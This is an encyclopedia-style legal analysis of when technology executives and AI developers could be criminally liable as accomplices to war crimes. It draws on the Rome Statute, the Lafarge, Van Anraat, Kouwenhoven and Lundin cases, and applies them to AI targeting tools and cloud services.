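# Criminal liability of technology executives and AI developers for aiding war crimes

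## Who can be charged, and what must be proved

A war crime is a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a court can punish an individual. Most people convicted of war crimes have been soldiers, militia leaders or politicians, but criminal law also punishes people who help with a crime. Armies buy their weapons from companies, and increasingly also the software that helps aim them. Courts have barely begun to consider whether technology executives and AI developers can be criminally liable when a military uses their products to commit war crimes.

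A perpetrator commits a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person. An accomplice helps or encourages the perpetrator, which lawyers call aiding and abetting. An AI targeting tool is software that identifies, ranks or recommends people or objects to attack, with a human making or approving the decision. An executive who sells one to an army would normally face a charge as an accomplice. The law on this comes from cases in older industries. The closest are the prosecutions of Frans van Anraat, who dealt in chemicals, and Guus Kouwenhoven, who dealt in timber, in the Netherlands, and of two Lundin Oil executives in Sweden.

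### People and companies

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague operates under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty that also defines the crimes the court can try. Article 25(1) gives the court power over "natural persons", meaning human beings. The ICC cannot try a company, which is a legal person (an entity that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties), but it can try the company's officers and engineers. According to an essay on arms manufacturers on the blog Rethinking SLIC, anyone in an executive position, including a chief technology officer, can be held responsible at the ICC for their own part in the firm's business, a principle that goes back to the trials of German industrialists after the Second World War. Because companies are excluded, the ICC cannot order the firm itself to pay reparations to victims.

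The drafters considered giving the court jurisdiction over companies too. France proposed this in April 1998, and the word "persons" in the draft left the matter open until the final conference in Rome that summer. France narrowed its text as the talks went on. A late version excluded states and public bodies, and allowed judgment against a company only after an individual who controlled it had been convicted of committing the crime on its behalf and with its consent. The legal scholar Marina Aksenova (2021), in *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law*, attributes the proposal's failure partly to legal tradition, since many states did not hold companies criminally liable at all. This was a problem because, under the principle of complementarity, the ICC acts only where national courts are unable or unwilling to. A state with no law of corporate crime could not have tried its own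 companies, and so could not have prevented the ICC from trying them.

National law can go further than the treaty. In France, a company is liable for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. The case of the cement maker Lafarge is closely watched. Its Syrian subsidiary kept a plant running at Jalabiya, in the north of the country, during the civil war, and paid armed groups, including Islamic State, to let staff and goods through. Islamic State seized the plant in September 2014. In 2016, two NGOs, Sherpa and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), and eleven former employees filed a complaint that led to two separate cases.

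The Lafarge case that has reached judgment concerns financing terrorism. On 13 April 2026 the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris convicted the company and eight individuals over payments of 5,593,897 euros, most of them made in 2013 and 2014 (*16e chambre correctionnelle*, 2026). It sentenced Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, to six years in prison and fined the company 1.125 million euros, in addition to a customs fine that the company shares with four of the men. The court found that Lafont had allowed the plant to keep operating with precise knowledge of the payments this entailed. Kiefer and Lavite, who work for the two NGOs, add in *An unprecedented verdict* (2026) that the judges looked past the formal corporate structure: one executive had described the Syrian subsidiary as a "paper structure", and only the chief executive could have decided to close the plant. The judgment is not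 final, because the company and all eight co-defendants have appealed (AA, *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria*, 2026). In May the Cour d'appel de Paris released Lafont and the former deputy chief executive, Christian Herrault, under supervision until the new trial (*Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme*, 2026).

The other case, for complicity in crimes against humanity, is graver and much less advanced. Investigating judges first charged the company in June 2018. The Paris appeal judges struck out the charge in November 2019, France's highest criminal court set their decision aside in September 2021, and the appeal judges upheld the charge in May 2022 (Opinio Juris, *Multinational Lafarge Facing Unprecedented Charges for International Crimes*, 2022). According to Dubois in *Lafarge* (2025), the investigators split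 this part from the financing case in 2023, and the charge became final in 2024. Dubois adds that only the company, and none of its executives, is under investigation for it, and that any trial could be years away. The investigation was still open in April 2026.

The two Lafarge cases concern the same payments but require different proof. Financing terrorism requires a payment made with knowledge of where the money is going. For complicity in crimes against humanity, a court must also find that Islamic State committed those crimes and that the payments helped. The 2026 convictions for financing terrorism therefore do not establish that Lafarge or its managers were accomplices to crimes against humanity. Neither case includes a charge of war crimes.

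### Which court could try an executive

The ICC has jurisdiction if the crime took place on the territory of a member state or the accused is a national of one. ECCHR and other NGOs relied on nationality in 2019, when they asked the ICC prosecutor to look at executives of European companies that had supplied fighter jets and other equipment for the Saudi-led bombing of Yemen. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen were not members, but Aksenova points out that this was no obstacle because the executives came from member states (Germany, Italy, Spain, France and Britain).

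The United States and Israel have not joined the ICC, so the court cannot base jurisdiction on nationality for most executives of American and Israeli companies. It can still try a national of a non-member state for a crime committed in a member state, though both governments reject that position. Palestine became a member in 2015, and in November 2024 ICC judges relied on its membership to issue arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. By the same reasoning, the court would have jurisdiction over an American who aided a war crime in Gaza. If the war crime took place in a non-member state, the court could act only if that state accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the situation, and the United States can veto a referral.

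An executive who never went near the war may still fall under the ICC's jurisdiction. In 2011 its judges accepted jurisdiction over Callixte Mbarushimana, a Rwandan official of a militia in eastern Congo who had worked from Paris, even though Rwanda is not a member of the court. They then declined to send him to trial because the evidence was too weak. France is a member, however, so a defendant who never left California could still argue that none of their own conduct took place on a member's soil. The usual answer is that jurisdiction depends on where the crime took place, not where the help was given. In practice the ICC has no police and relies on its members to make arrests, so such a defendant would mostly risk arrest when traveling.

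National courts may matter more. Some states claim universal jurisdiction, the power to try grave international crimes committed abroad, even by foreigners. In *Profiting from Atrocity*, Segneri lists France and the Netherlands among the countries with laws for prosecuting such crimes at home, and criticizes Britain for limiting atrocity cases to individuals and setting overly restrictive residency requirements. Most of these laws require some link to the country, often the suspect's presence or residence. The US War Crimes Act of 1996 covers offenders who are US nationals, including executives, and, since January 2023, anyone present in the United States. Prosecutors brought the first case under it only in December 2023, against four Russia-affiliated soldiers, so the risk of US prosecution is mostly theoretical for an executive in good standing with the US government.

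Private executives have no official immunity. Managers of state-owned weapons companies might try to claim it, because some scholars, as Segneri notes, would extend state immunity to companies that act as an arm of the state.

### The crime and the contribution

To convict an accomplice, the prosecution must prove that someone else committed the war crime, although no court need have convicted that person first. Civilian deaths alone are not enough to prove a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, an attack is a war crime if, for instance, the attacker meant to hit civilians or knew that the harm to them would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Evidence of what the attacker intended or knew is usually held by an army that does not want to share it.

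The accused must also have helped with the crime. Most international tribunals have required a substantial contribution, meaning help that had a real effect on the crime, even if the crime could have happened without it. Encouragement can count as well as equipment. The classic supplier case is a 1946 British military trial over Zyklon B, a pesticide the SS used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. The court convicted Bruno Tesch, who owned the firm that supplied the gas, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher. For software engineers, the acquittal of the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, is at least as relevant as the convictions. The court acquitted him after its legal adviser pointed out that nothing showed he could have influenced or stopped the deliveries.

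For a short time, prosecutors had to prove more. In 2013 the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, because his supplies had gone to the Bosnian Serb war effort in general and the prosecution had not shown that he "specifically directed" them to crimes. If that rule had lasted, it would have protected almost any supplier to an army that fights lawfully some of the time. The Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to follow it later that year, when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, for arming rebels, and the Yugoslavia tribunal itself dropped it in January 2014.

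Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, which covers aiding and abetting, does not include a requirement that the help be "substantial". Early ICC decisions added that requirement, but a pre-trial chamber rejected it in 2014, in a case about the bribing of witnesses by the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and his associates. The chamber held that the help only had to have some effect on the offence. Aksenova doubts that the difference matters much, since both versions require a real connection between the help and the crime. For arms, the clearest proof is a fragment at the scene with the maker's markings, which is hard to collect after an air strike. She suggests that delivery records can be used instead, and that a supplier who keeps delivering and maintaining equipment over a long period may be guilty of encouragement. Software often produces logs, which could also serve as evidence.

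### What the accomplice must know or want

Courts disagree most about the accomplice's state of mind. The Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone tribunals applied a knowledge test, under which the accomplice must know that the help assists a crime but need not want the crime or know exactly which crime it is. In *Furundžija* (1998), the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was enough for the accomplice to be aware that one of several crimes would probably be committed, provided that one of them was. In Taylor's case, the Sierra Leone judges also accepted awareness of a substantial likelihood that the help would assist a crime.

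French law is similar. *Appeal No 19-87.367* (2021), the Court of Cassation's ruling on Lafarge, held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not belong to the group that commits them or approve of what it does. The accomplice need only be aware of the crimes and of helping with them. The lower judges had reasoned that Lafarge paid the group only to keep its plant running. The high court replied that a commercial aim "relates to motive rather than intent", and that the same rule applies to companies and individuals. The ruling is less useful against a technology company that supplies a national army, because the court stressed that Lafarge's money had gone to an organisation whose purpose was "purely criminal". A national army is not such an organisation, so the supplier would have to know much more than who its customer was.

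Dutch law sets the lowest standard of intent among the legal systems relevant here. It accepts conditional intent, which requires that there was a considerable chance a result would follow, and that the accused knew of that chance and accepted it. Someone who saw the risk but honestly trusted that the result would not follow was careless, perhaps grossly, but did not have conditional intent. In complicity cases, Dutch courts apply this test to both the help and the crime it serves.

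Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute is, on its face, stricter than any of these. It covers a person who aids, abets or otherwise assists "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime", which lawyers call the purpose test. Suppose a supplier reads credible reports that an air force is bombing apartment blocks to kill the civilians in them, and renews the maintenance contract anyway because the fee is good. Under the knowledge test, she has the required state of mind if she knows that her work helps with those raids. In a Dutch court, it would be enough that she accepted a considerable chance that it does. Under Article 25(3)(c), the result depends on what "purpose" means, and ICC judges have disagreed about that.

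### The seller who only wants the money

On the strict reading she is not liable, at least under this provision. A pre-trial chamber took that view in the Mbarushimana case in 2011, writing that "knowledge is not enough for responsibility under this Article". Rethinking SLIC defends it at length. A treaty's words carry their ordinary meaning unless there is reason to depart from it, and acting for the purpose of facilitating a crime ordinarily means wanting to make the crime easier. The negotiators seem to have chosen the word "purpose" deliberately. The purpose requirement also balances the rest of the provision, which requires less of a contribution than the older tribunals did.

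A trial chamber reached the opposite conclusion in 2016, in the same witness-bribery case against Bemba and others. It agreed that knowledge alone was not enough, but applied the higher standard only to the accomplice's own act of facilitation, not to the principal offence. For the offence, the judges applied the treaty's default rule in Article 30, under which awareness that the offence will occur in the ordinary course of events is enough. Aksenova welcomes this because it brings the ICC close to the knowledge test. An arms supplier would meet this standard by intending to supply the arms while knowing of the crimes they serve.

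"Rethinking SLIC" objects that nobody ships weapons by accident. If purpose means only that the seller meant to provide something useful, every seller has it, and the drafters had no reason to include the word. The chamber gave its view in one sentence of a 458-page judgment and cited no authority that supported it, and the view was never tested on appeal. This is a strong objection. Even if the ruling stands, it would not lower the ICC's standard to the Dutch one, because ICC judges have read the default rule to require near certainty that the crime will follow, so a seller who merely ran a risk would not be liable.

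The German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend has proposed an intermediate reading. An arms dealer must have the purpose of facilitating a dictator's use of armed force, but need only know that the dictator will use it against unarmed civilians. The purpose requirement would still limit liability, depending on what a supplier sells. A seller of a tool for choosing targets would find it hard to deny wanting to facilitate attacks, while a seller of office software or general data storage could plausibly deny it.

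The purpose of aiding a crime need not be the defendant's only purpose, and courts usually have to infer it from conduct. Aksenova argues that a company that keeps renewing its contracts with a force it knows is committing crimes has made a conscious choice to contribute, and that the renewals can be evidence of purpose even if money was the main reason. Segneri reports that some human rights lawyers consider any requirement of specific intent unrealistic, given how businesses contribute to crimes.

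A profit motive is no defence, since a hired killer also wants only the money. But the killer has to bring about the death to earn it, whereas most suppliers get paid whether or not a crime takes place. The supplier in the example would be just as content if the air force kept its planes on the ground. Her renewals show that she was willing to tolerate the crimes, which is very nearly conditional intent but not yet purpose on the strict reading. A fee that rises with the number of unlawful strikes might show purpose, as might changes to the product that make sense only if the seller wants those strikes to go more smoothly. Continued supply with knowledge of the crimes can support an inference of purpose, but on the wording of the treaty it seems not enough on its own to establish it.

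### Contributing to a group's crime

A prosecutor at the ICC may not need to win that argument, because Article 25(3)(d) covers a person who "in any other way contributes" to a crime by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose". The contribution must be intentional, and the accused must either (i) aim to further the group's criminal activity or criminal purpose, or (ii) act "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". The essay on Rethinking SLIC calls this the real outer limit of complicity at the ICC and predicts that prosecutors will prefer it for anyone who only provided assistance.

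In March 2014 an ICC trial chamber convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, on this basis for, among other things, getting weapons to the men who attacked the village of Bogoro. The judges held that a contribution is significant if it affects whether the crime occurs or how it is committed, and that the weapons had given the attackers a military advantage that let them carry out the attack. Katanga was not an outside merchant, but the wording of the provision does not exclude merchants.

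Under Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, the prosecution must connect the help to the crime and not just to the group's general activities. Under (ii), it must also prove that the accused knew the group intended to commit each crime. Reports by journalists, governments and NGOs can help prove that knowledge. Defining the group is harder. The judges in Katanga's case did not require a formal plan, and accepted that a common purpose could arise on the spot and be inferred from concerted action. That test suits a militia that sets out to wipe out a village, but Aksenova considers it an open question whether a coalition of states that presents its bombing as an ordinary war effort is such a group. An air force carries out lawful and unlawful strikes under the same command, often with the same software. A prosecutor would probably have to name a smaller group, such as the officers who adopted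 a policy of attacking homes, and then show that the supplier knew what those officers intended.

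## Businessmen prosecuted for aiding war crimes: Van Anraat, Kouwenhoven and Lundin

Allied courts tried dozens of German businessmen after the Second World War. American judges at Nuremberg convicted eleven of twelve defendants from the arms maker Krupp and thirteen of 23 from the chemical company IG Farben, mostly for plunder and forced labour in which their own firms had taken part. Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher were suppliers rather than direct participants, and the British hanged them both. Their firm had kept increasing its deliveries of Zyklon B to the SS, to nearly two tons a month for Auschwitz by early 1944, and the court accepted that they knew what the gas was for. At Nuremberg, IG Farben directors who sat on the board of another Zyklon B company were acquitted of the charge over the gas because prosecutors could not show that they knew its purpose. Courts heard almost no similar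 cases for the next sixty years.

### Van Anraat and the raw material for mustard gas

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq thiodiglycol, a chemical used in inks and textile dyeing. A single reaction turns it into mustard gas, which blisters the skin, eyes and lungs. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian troops and civilians during their 1980 to 1988 war, and against its own Kurdish population. In March 1988 a gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed thousands of people.

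The Court of Appeal in The Hague found in 2007 that Van Anraat had made twenty shipments of thiodiglycol to Iraq between 1985 and early 1988, totaling more than 1,100 tons. He bought the chemical in the United States and Japan and sold it through companies in several countries. He supplied at least 38 percent of the thiodiglycol that Iraq received between 1980 and 1988. The other suppliers had stopped by 1984, so from 1985 Iraq depended on him completely. The European Court of Human Rights reproduces long passages of the judgment in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010).

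Nobody could trace a particular drum of the chemical to a particular shell, but the judges thought it very likely that some of the first year's deliveries, about 197 tons, had ended up in munitions used in the attacks of 1987 and 1988. They treated Iraq's dependence on a single seller as conclusive, although Dutch law did not require such dependence. The International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* explains that an accomplice's help need not be indispensable, as long as it promoted the crime or made it easier.

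The court found that Van Anraat knew his thiodiglycol went into mustard gas, that Iraq was fighting a long war, and that it had already used the gas. He was therefore well aware that Iraq would use it again "in the ordinary course of events". The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the weapon, so anyone who knew that Iraq would use the gas in the war knew of a war crime, whoever the target was. The Dutch Supreme Court also relied on the fact that he remained Iraq's only supplier after the Halabja attack, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009). This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the appeal judges dated his last deliveries to the spring of 1988, so little of the trade can have come after the attack.

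Prosecutors also charged him with complicity in genocide, which requires that the perpetrators intended to destroy a group as such. The District Court in The Hague found in 2005 that the Iraqi campaign against the Kurds met that definition. It followed the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule that an accomplice must know of the perpetrators' genocidal intent, which a trader might not know of even if he knew that Iraq was gassing people. The International Crimes Database reports that the court acquitted Van Anraat because nothing proved he had that knowledge. The appeal court also acquitted him, but on grounds that Van der Wilt, in *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* (2008), describes as significantly different. The appeal court noted that Dutch law might accept conditional intent for this charge, found that the evidence did not establish even that, and left open which standard applied.

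The District Court sentenced Van Anraat to 15 years in prison. In May 2007 the appeal court raised this to 17 years, two more than the prosecution had asked for and three below the maximum. It held against him that he had continued while other suppliers pulled out under international pressure, had acted only for profit, and showed no remorse. In June 2009 the Supreme Court reduced the sentence to 16 and a half years because the proceedings had lasted too long. It also confirmed that Dutch courts had universal jurisdiction over these crimes, and rejected his complaint that the phrase "laws and customs of war" was too vague for a trader to know what it prohibited. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed his application a year later.

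Van Anraat's knowledge went well beyond conditional intent, so he would probably have been convicted under the international tribunals' knowledge test too. He might have been acquitted under a strict purpose test, because the appeal court found that he had no sympathy with the regime's aims and wanted only the money.

### Kouwenhoven and Charles Taylor's war

Guus Kouwenhoven had done business in Liberia since the 1980s and ran two logging companies there during the civil war of 1999 to 2003. His interests were tied to those of President Charles Taylor. Unlike Van Anraat, who had sold from a distance, Kouwenhoven worked in the country where Taylor's forces were fighting.

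Dutch courts took twelve years to convict Kouwenhoven of complicity in war crimes. In 2006 the District Court in The Hague convicted him of smuggling arms but not of complicity in war crimes, and in 2008 the appeal court in The Hague acquitted him of all charges for lack of reliable evidence. In 2010 the Supreme Court sent the case to a different appeal court, in 's-Hertogenbosch. According to *19 years prison sentence for illegal arms trafficking* (2017), published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary, the new investigation included inspections in Liberia and testimony from dozens of witnesses in the Netherlands, Liberia, the United States and Hong Kong, some of them anonymous. The judges found that the evidence now formed a consistent picture. On 21 April 2017 they convicted him of breaking the UN arms embargo and of complicity in war crimes, and sentenced him to 19 years in prison.

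Kouwenhoven used the logging companies to import arms, store them and distribute them to Taylor's forces, and he also provided personnel and other resources. The crimes included murder, rape, pillage and inhumane treatment in Liberia and neighbouring Guinea between August 2000 and December 2002. The court held him liable both for crimes that soldiers committed with his weapons and for crimes that followed indirectly from their use, according to CGLJ's *Dutch Businessman Convicted of War Crimes Committed in Liberia and Guinea* (2017). The second category is important because it can include looting by a soldier who never fired a supplied bullet but whose unit used the weapons to take the village.

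Sluiter and Yau point out in *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes* that the two Dutch convictions seem to rest on quite different degrees of contribution. Iraq's gas programme depended on Van Anraat's deliveries. The court that convicted Kouwenhoven required a much smaller contribution, because Dutch law requires only that the help had a certain effect on the crime. Philosophers disagree about whether even that should be necessary. John Gardner argues that an accomplice must make a difference to how much wrongdoing there is. Christopher Kutz replies that a guard who deliberately fails to sound the alarm is complicit in a burglary even if he causes nothing.

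Sluiter and Yau see a case for dropping the causation requirement when the crimes are mass atrocities. When several dealers arm the same force, it may be practically impossible to show whose rifles made a difference to which killing, and acquitting all of them would be hard to accept. Sluiter and Yau suggest that supplying weapons despite the risk that they would be used for such crimes could be enough for liability. But nearly every arms sale carries some such risk. If prosecutors no longer had to prove that the sale affected the crime, only the intent requirement would protect the seller, and that requirement is already easy to meet in Dutch law.

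The judges had to decide whether Kouwenhoven had "consciously accepted the probability" that Taylor's forces would commit war crimes, as the law report *The “Kouwenhoven” Case* (2021) puts it. They found that he had, although they thought he had acted to protect his income and investments rather than out of political conviction. Kouwenhoven denied the facts throughout and gave no account of his motives, which made it hard for him to argue that he had merely been careless. He had also worked in Liberia for so long that he could hardly claim not to know how Taylor's men fought.

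In December 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It rejected the argument that an amnesty Taylor had proclaimed in 2003 barred a Dutch prosecution, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Supreme Court of Netherlands convicts timber dealer for complicity in war crimes* (2018). The appeal court had ordered Kouwenhoven's imprisonment although he was 74 and in fragile health, but he was in South Africa. Police arrested him there in December 2017 at the Netherlands' request, a court released him on bail, and years of litigation over his extradition followed. Apart from time in custody before his acquittal in 2008, there is no sign that he has served the sentence.

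### Lundin and the demand for security

Swedish prosecutors say that two executives of the Swedish company Lundin Oil helped Sudan's army commit war crimes by asking it to make an area safe for drilling. The company did not supply Sudan with weapons or chemicals. In February 1997 it signed an agreement with the Sudanese government, through a subsidiary, to look for oil in Block 5A, an area of about 30,000 square kilometres in what is now South Sudan. The government was fighting a civil war there against the Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA) and other armed groups.

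The accused are Ian Lundin, chief executive from 1998 to 2002, and Alexandre Schneiter, then vice president. According to Stockholm District Court's *Trial commences in case regarding complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2023), the charges concern military operations between May 1999 and March 2003, in which the army and allied militias allegedly attacked civilians systematically, or at least carried out indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks. The indictment covers Lundin for that whole period but Schneiter only from October 2000, according to *Prosecution for complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* by Åklagarmyndigheten, the prosecution authority. The alleged attacks include bombing from transport planes, shooting at civilians from helicopters, and burning villages and crops.

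The prosecution's account begins in May 1999, when attackers killed guards at the company's drilling site at Thar Jath and the army moved into the block. A local peace agreement made southern forces, not the army, responsible for security there, but prosecutors say the company then asked for the army instead. Civil Rights Defenders' *Report 4*, part of the Swedish human rights group's record of the trial, describes internal reports recommending that only the army guard future operations. The central document, a weekly report, states that the company now required a 50-kilometre secure zone around its operations. This zone covers much of Block 5A, and prosecutors argue that the army could establish such control only by attacking, according to JusticeInfo's *Prison sentences sought for the two Lundin executives*.

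The second form of help was an all-weather road, which the company agreed to finance and build through an area that the army did not control. An annex to the agreement made the army responsible for protecting the road. Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister who had sat on the company's board, testified that nobody can build a road through territory the military does not hold. Prosecutor Karolina Wieslander told the court that Lundin's crime was complete when he signed. From 2001 the company planned further roads for seismic surveys, which Schneiter led, and it acknowledged in internal reports that the army would first have to secure the land.

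Prosecutors chose to argue only that the accused had reckless intent, the lowest form of intent in Swedish law. It requires that the men were aware of the risk that the army would commit these crimes and were indifferent to whether it did, which is close to Dutch conditional intent. Civil Rights Defenders' *Report 76* sets out the evidence the prosecutors relied on. The company had assessed the regime's record before signing in 1997, and by late 1999 it was preparing replies to criticism from NGOs. Its own staff later reported burned villages. After attacks in late 2001, internal reports mentioned displacement and the "cleansing" of areas, but the plans went ahead. Prosecutors say management dismissed such reports as speculation and relied on security staff whom the government controlled.

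Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Lundin, the longest fixed term available, and six for Schneiter. They also want the court to ban both men from running businesses for ten years and to detain them when it gives judgment, because they are Swiss citizens and Switzerland would not extradite them. They seek a fine of 3 million kronor from the company, now called Orrön Energy, and the forfeiture of its gains from selling Block 5A in 2003. They first estimated those gains at about 1.39 billion kronor, then raised the figure to about 2.4 billion in their closing arguments.

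### What the Lundin defence answers

Both men deny the charges. Their lawyers first challenged the proof of the attacks themselves. Prosecutors had urged the judges to consider the overall pattern, and the defence replied that the individual attacks must be proved first. By its count, 19 of the 32 plaintiffs who testified described events outside the time or area of the indictment, and almost all of them had changed their accounts. It traced a figure of 6,000 burned homes, which had reached the UN through NGO and press reports, back to the SPLA's leader. Schneiter's lawyer Per E. Samuelsson added that there is "no crime called 'unlawful warfare'". JusticeInfo's *Schneiter's defence* reports the argument that a court must examine each attack to judge whether soldiers believed they were hitting a military target or whether the harm to civilians was disproportionate. This is a serious objection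 to a charge covering almost four years. A consistent pattern can help prove that individual attacks were deliberate, but prosecutors must still prove some of those attacks.

The defence next argued that the alleged help never reached anyone who committed a crime. According to JusticeInfo's *Lundin's defence makes their case*, the defence said that contractors or security staff had set the 50-kilometre zone in the weekly report as a safety condition, that nobody sent it to the government, and that the report recorded the condition as unmet. Schneiter had also drawn three green lines on a map for a meeting in Khartoum to show future exploration, and his lawyers said there was no evidence that the lines ever reached a commander. Asked how the company's messages had reached the perpetrators, prosecutors answered that the help went to senior figures in the regime and not directly to soldiers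 or militiamen.

That answer may be enough in law, since Swedish law punishes anyone who furthers a crime "by advice or deed" and does not require contact with the person who commits it. But it leaves a gap in the evidence, because prosecutors must show that the company's wishes made some difference to what the army did, and an army fighting over oil had its own reasons to take the block. The road agreement is the stronger part of their case here, because the government was a party to it and so knew what the company wanted.

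The lawyers also argued that the company needed peace, because work stopped whenever fighting broke out. They said that the conflicts between southern groups had begun before the company arrived and continued after it left, that the army was meant to serve as a guard force, and that the documents contained no request for an offensive. They called an offensive in May 1999 implausible because the rainy season had begun and the block was turning to swamp. But a company can want peace and still accept that an army will use violence to achieve it. Lundin's lawyers told the court that there was "not a trace" of a change in his attitude to civilians. That would be a good answer to an accusation that he wanted people killed, but reckless intent requires only that he was indifferent to the risk.

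Each man also says that he did not make the decisions. Lundin's lawyers say he chaired a parent company and had no operational responsibility for the project, which Lundin Oil shared with Austrian, Malaysian and Sudanese partners. "There is a difference between receiving information and making decisions," one of them said. Schneiter called himself a "sub-surface guy", a geologist who advised on where the oil might be. Prosecutors reply that the head office in Geneva made the real decisions, and that both men had the final say over work programmes before the partners formally approved them.

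The trial ended on 28 May 2026. If the court acquits both men, the defence teams and the company will seek 819 million kronor in costs from the Swedish state, according to JusticeInfo's *End of the Lundin trial*. The judges postponed their decision from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 because they needed more time to write it, according to Stockholm District Court's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026).

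### Product, proximity and warnings

During the Lundin trial, prosecutors compared the defendants to Van Anraat, who had also carried on for profit when others withdrew. Schneiter's lawyers rejected the analogy, and they have a point about the product. Thiodiglycol has innocent uses, but once Van Anraat knew that Iraq was turning it into a banned weapon, no lawful military use remained. Rifles have lawful uses in war, so Kouwenhoven's judges had to look at who received them. A request for security is even less specific, since armies lawfully guard oil installations all over the world. Prosecutors therefore have to prove both that this army could be expected to provide security by attacking civilians and that the two defendants understood this.

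Kouwenhoven was by far the closest to the perpetrators. His companies' staff and facilities were part of Taylor's supply system, which strengthened the case against him even though the goods were ordinary. Van Anraat had no comparable role in Iraq's military operations, and his conviction shows that a supplier far from the battlefield can be guilty if the product and the buyer's past conduct leave little doubt about its use. Lundin and Schneiter fall somewhere between the two. Their company dealt regularly with the government and relied on its forces for protection, but it is disputed whether the most incriminating request ever left the company.

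The three cases also differed in the warnings available. Van Anraat could see other suppliers leaving the trade, and the UN embargo made any delivery of arms to Liberia illegal, whatever Kouwenhoven believed about Taylor's army. Lundin Oil broke no embargo, and its lawyers stress that neither the UN, the EU nor Sweden had sanctions against oil operations in Sudan at the time. Its warnings came from journalists, NGOs and its own staff over several years. The evidence of the company's knowledge is therefore weaker for the alleged demand of May 1999 than for the roads it was still planning in 2001, after reports of attacks on civilians had reached it.

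## Executives and suppliers of AI targeting tools as accomplices

As of December 2026, no prosecutor is publicly known to have charged a technology executive over the use of AI in a war crime, so the law has to be worked out from what these companies supply. According to the Asser Institute's *Who builds the war machine?* (2026), companies develop tools that support military decisions, provide cloud computing, and may work alongside armed forces. These activities differ in how closely they are connected to a particular strike.

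General cloud computing and general-purpose AI models are the hardest products for prosecutors to connect to a crime, because an army may use one account for payroll, medical records and intelligence. An accomplice's help need not be indispensable, so the supplier is not protected by the fact that the army could often buy the same storage elsewhere. If logs showed that analysts used recordings on the company's servers to choose a target, and the army then attacked that target unlawfully, the logs, unlike the size of the defence ministry's bill, would be evidence that the service had a real effect on the crime.

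A tool adapted to one military's needs is easier to connect to that military's attacks. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts* reports the argument that Palantir, whose Maven system the US military uses, is not a "neutral infrastructure provider" because it is embedded in the "targeting architecture". If a tool puts a person on a list and soldiers attack that person because of it, the contribution to the attack is plainly substantial. But most targeting is lawful, so involvement in it proves only the contribution. The prosecution must still prove that the attack was a crime and that the accused had a guilty state of mind.

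Continuing support matters mainly because suppliers may know more about the war when they provide it than they did when they delivered the product. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo explain in SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) that many AI products, unlike rifles, need constant monitoring, updates and refinements while in use. They add that some militaries lack the expertise to run these systems without the supplier's advice. Each update is a new act of assistance, and an engineer who knew nothing when the product shipped may know a great deal by the time of a later update.

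### The argument for exempting ordinary commerce

Many lawyers think that ordinary commercial services should not count as complicity. Nikola Hajdin calls these services "neutral business assistance", meaning generic goods or services sold legally at market rates and without the purpose of aiding a crime. According to Hajdin's *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, the prevailing view is that a business becomes an accomplice only when the aim of the transaction is to supply the means of committing the crime. Without such a limit, a company that supplies electricity to an air base would be at risk of liability once it learned from the news that the base was being used to commit war crimes.

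American civil courts have roughly distinguished between ordinary business with a wrongdoer and products customised for abuse. In 2009 a federal judge in New York considered claims that IBM had aided apartheid in South Africa. The judge rejected the claim over equipment that improved an arms manufacturer's logistics, calling it "merely doing business with a bad actor", but allowed a claim over systems customised to strip Black South Africans of their citizenship. An appeal court rejected that claim in 2015, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that IBM acted with the purpose of aiding the abuse. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by running platforms that the group could use like anyone else.

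Hajdin doubts that international criminal law contains such an exemption. Courts ask whether help had a substantial effect on the crime, and in practice even seemingly trivial help can meet that test. Hajdin would have judges weigh the harm done by the assistance against the social value of the cooperation. This would protect the power company, but a criminal court would have to put a value on cloud computing. The result would also depend on whether the court considered cloud services as a whole, which are enormously useful, or one more year of storage for one intelligence unit, which may not be.

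A company that sells a general service moves into the second category if it helps an army tune a model for target selection, even if it still labels the product as general. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) recounts how OpenAI, after a public backlash, clarified that its systems should not be used to directly facilitate lethal targeting. Such a ban in the terms of use helps an executive deny having had the purpose of aiding a crime, but it also shows that the company foresaw the danger, and it does little for a company that never enforces it.

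### The human crime behind the software

In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (2026), Antonio Coco notes that an accomplice's contribution may be remote from the crime in place and time, and that no prior agreement is needed. A developer far from the battlefield can therefore be liable for aiding a war crime. The developer's knowledge is harder to establish because AI systems are complex and sometimes unpredictable.

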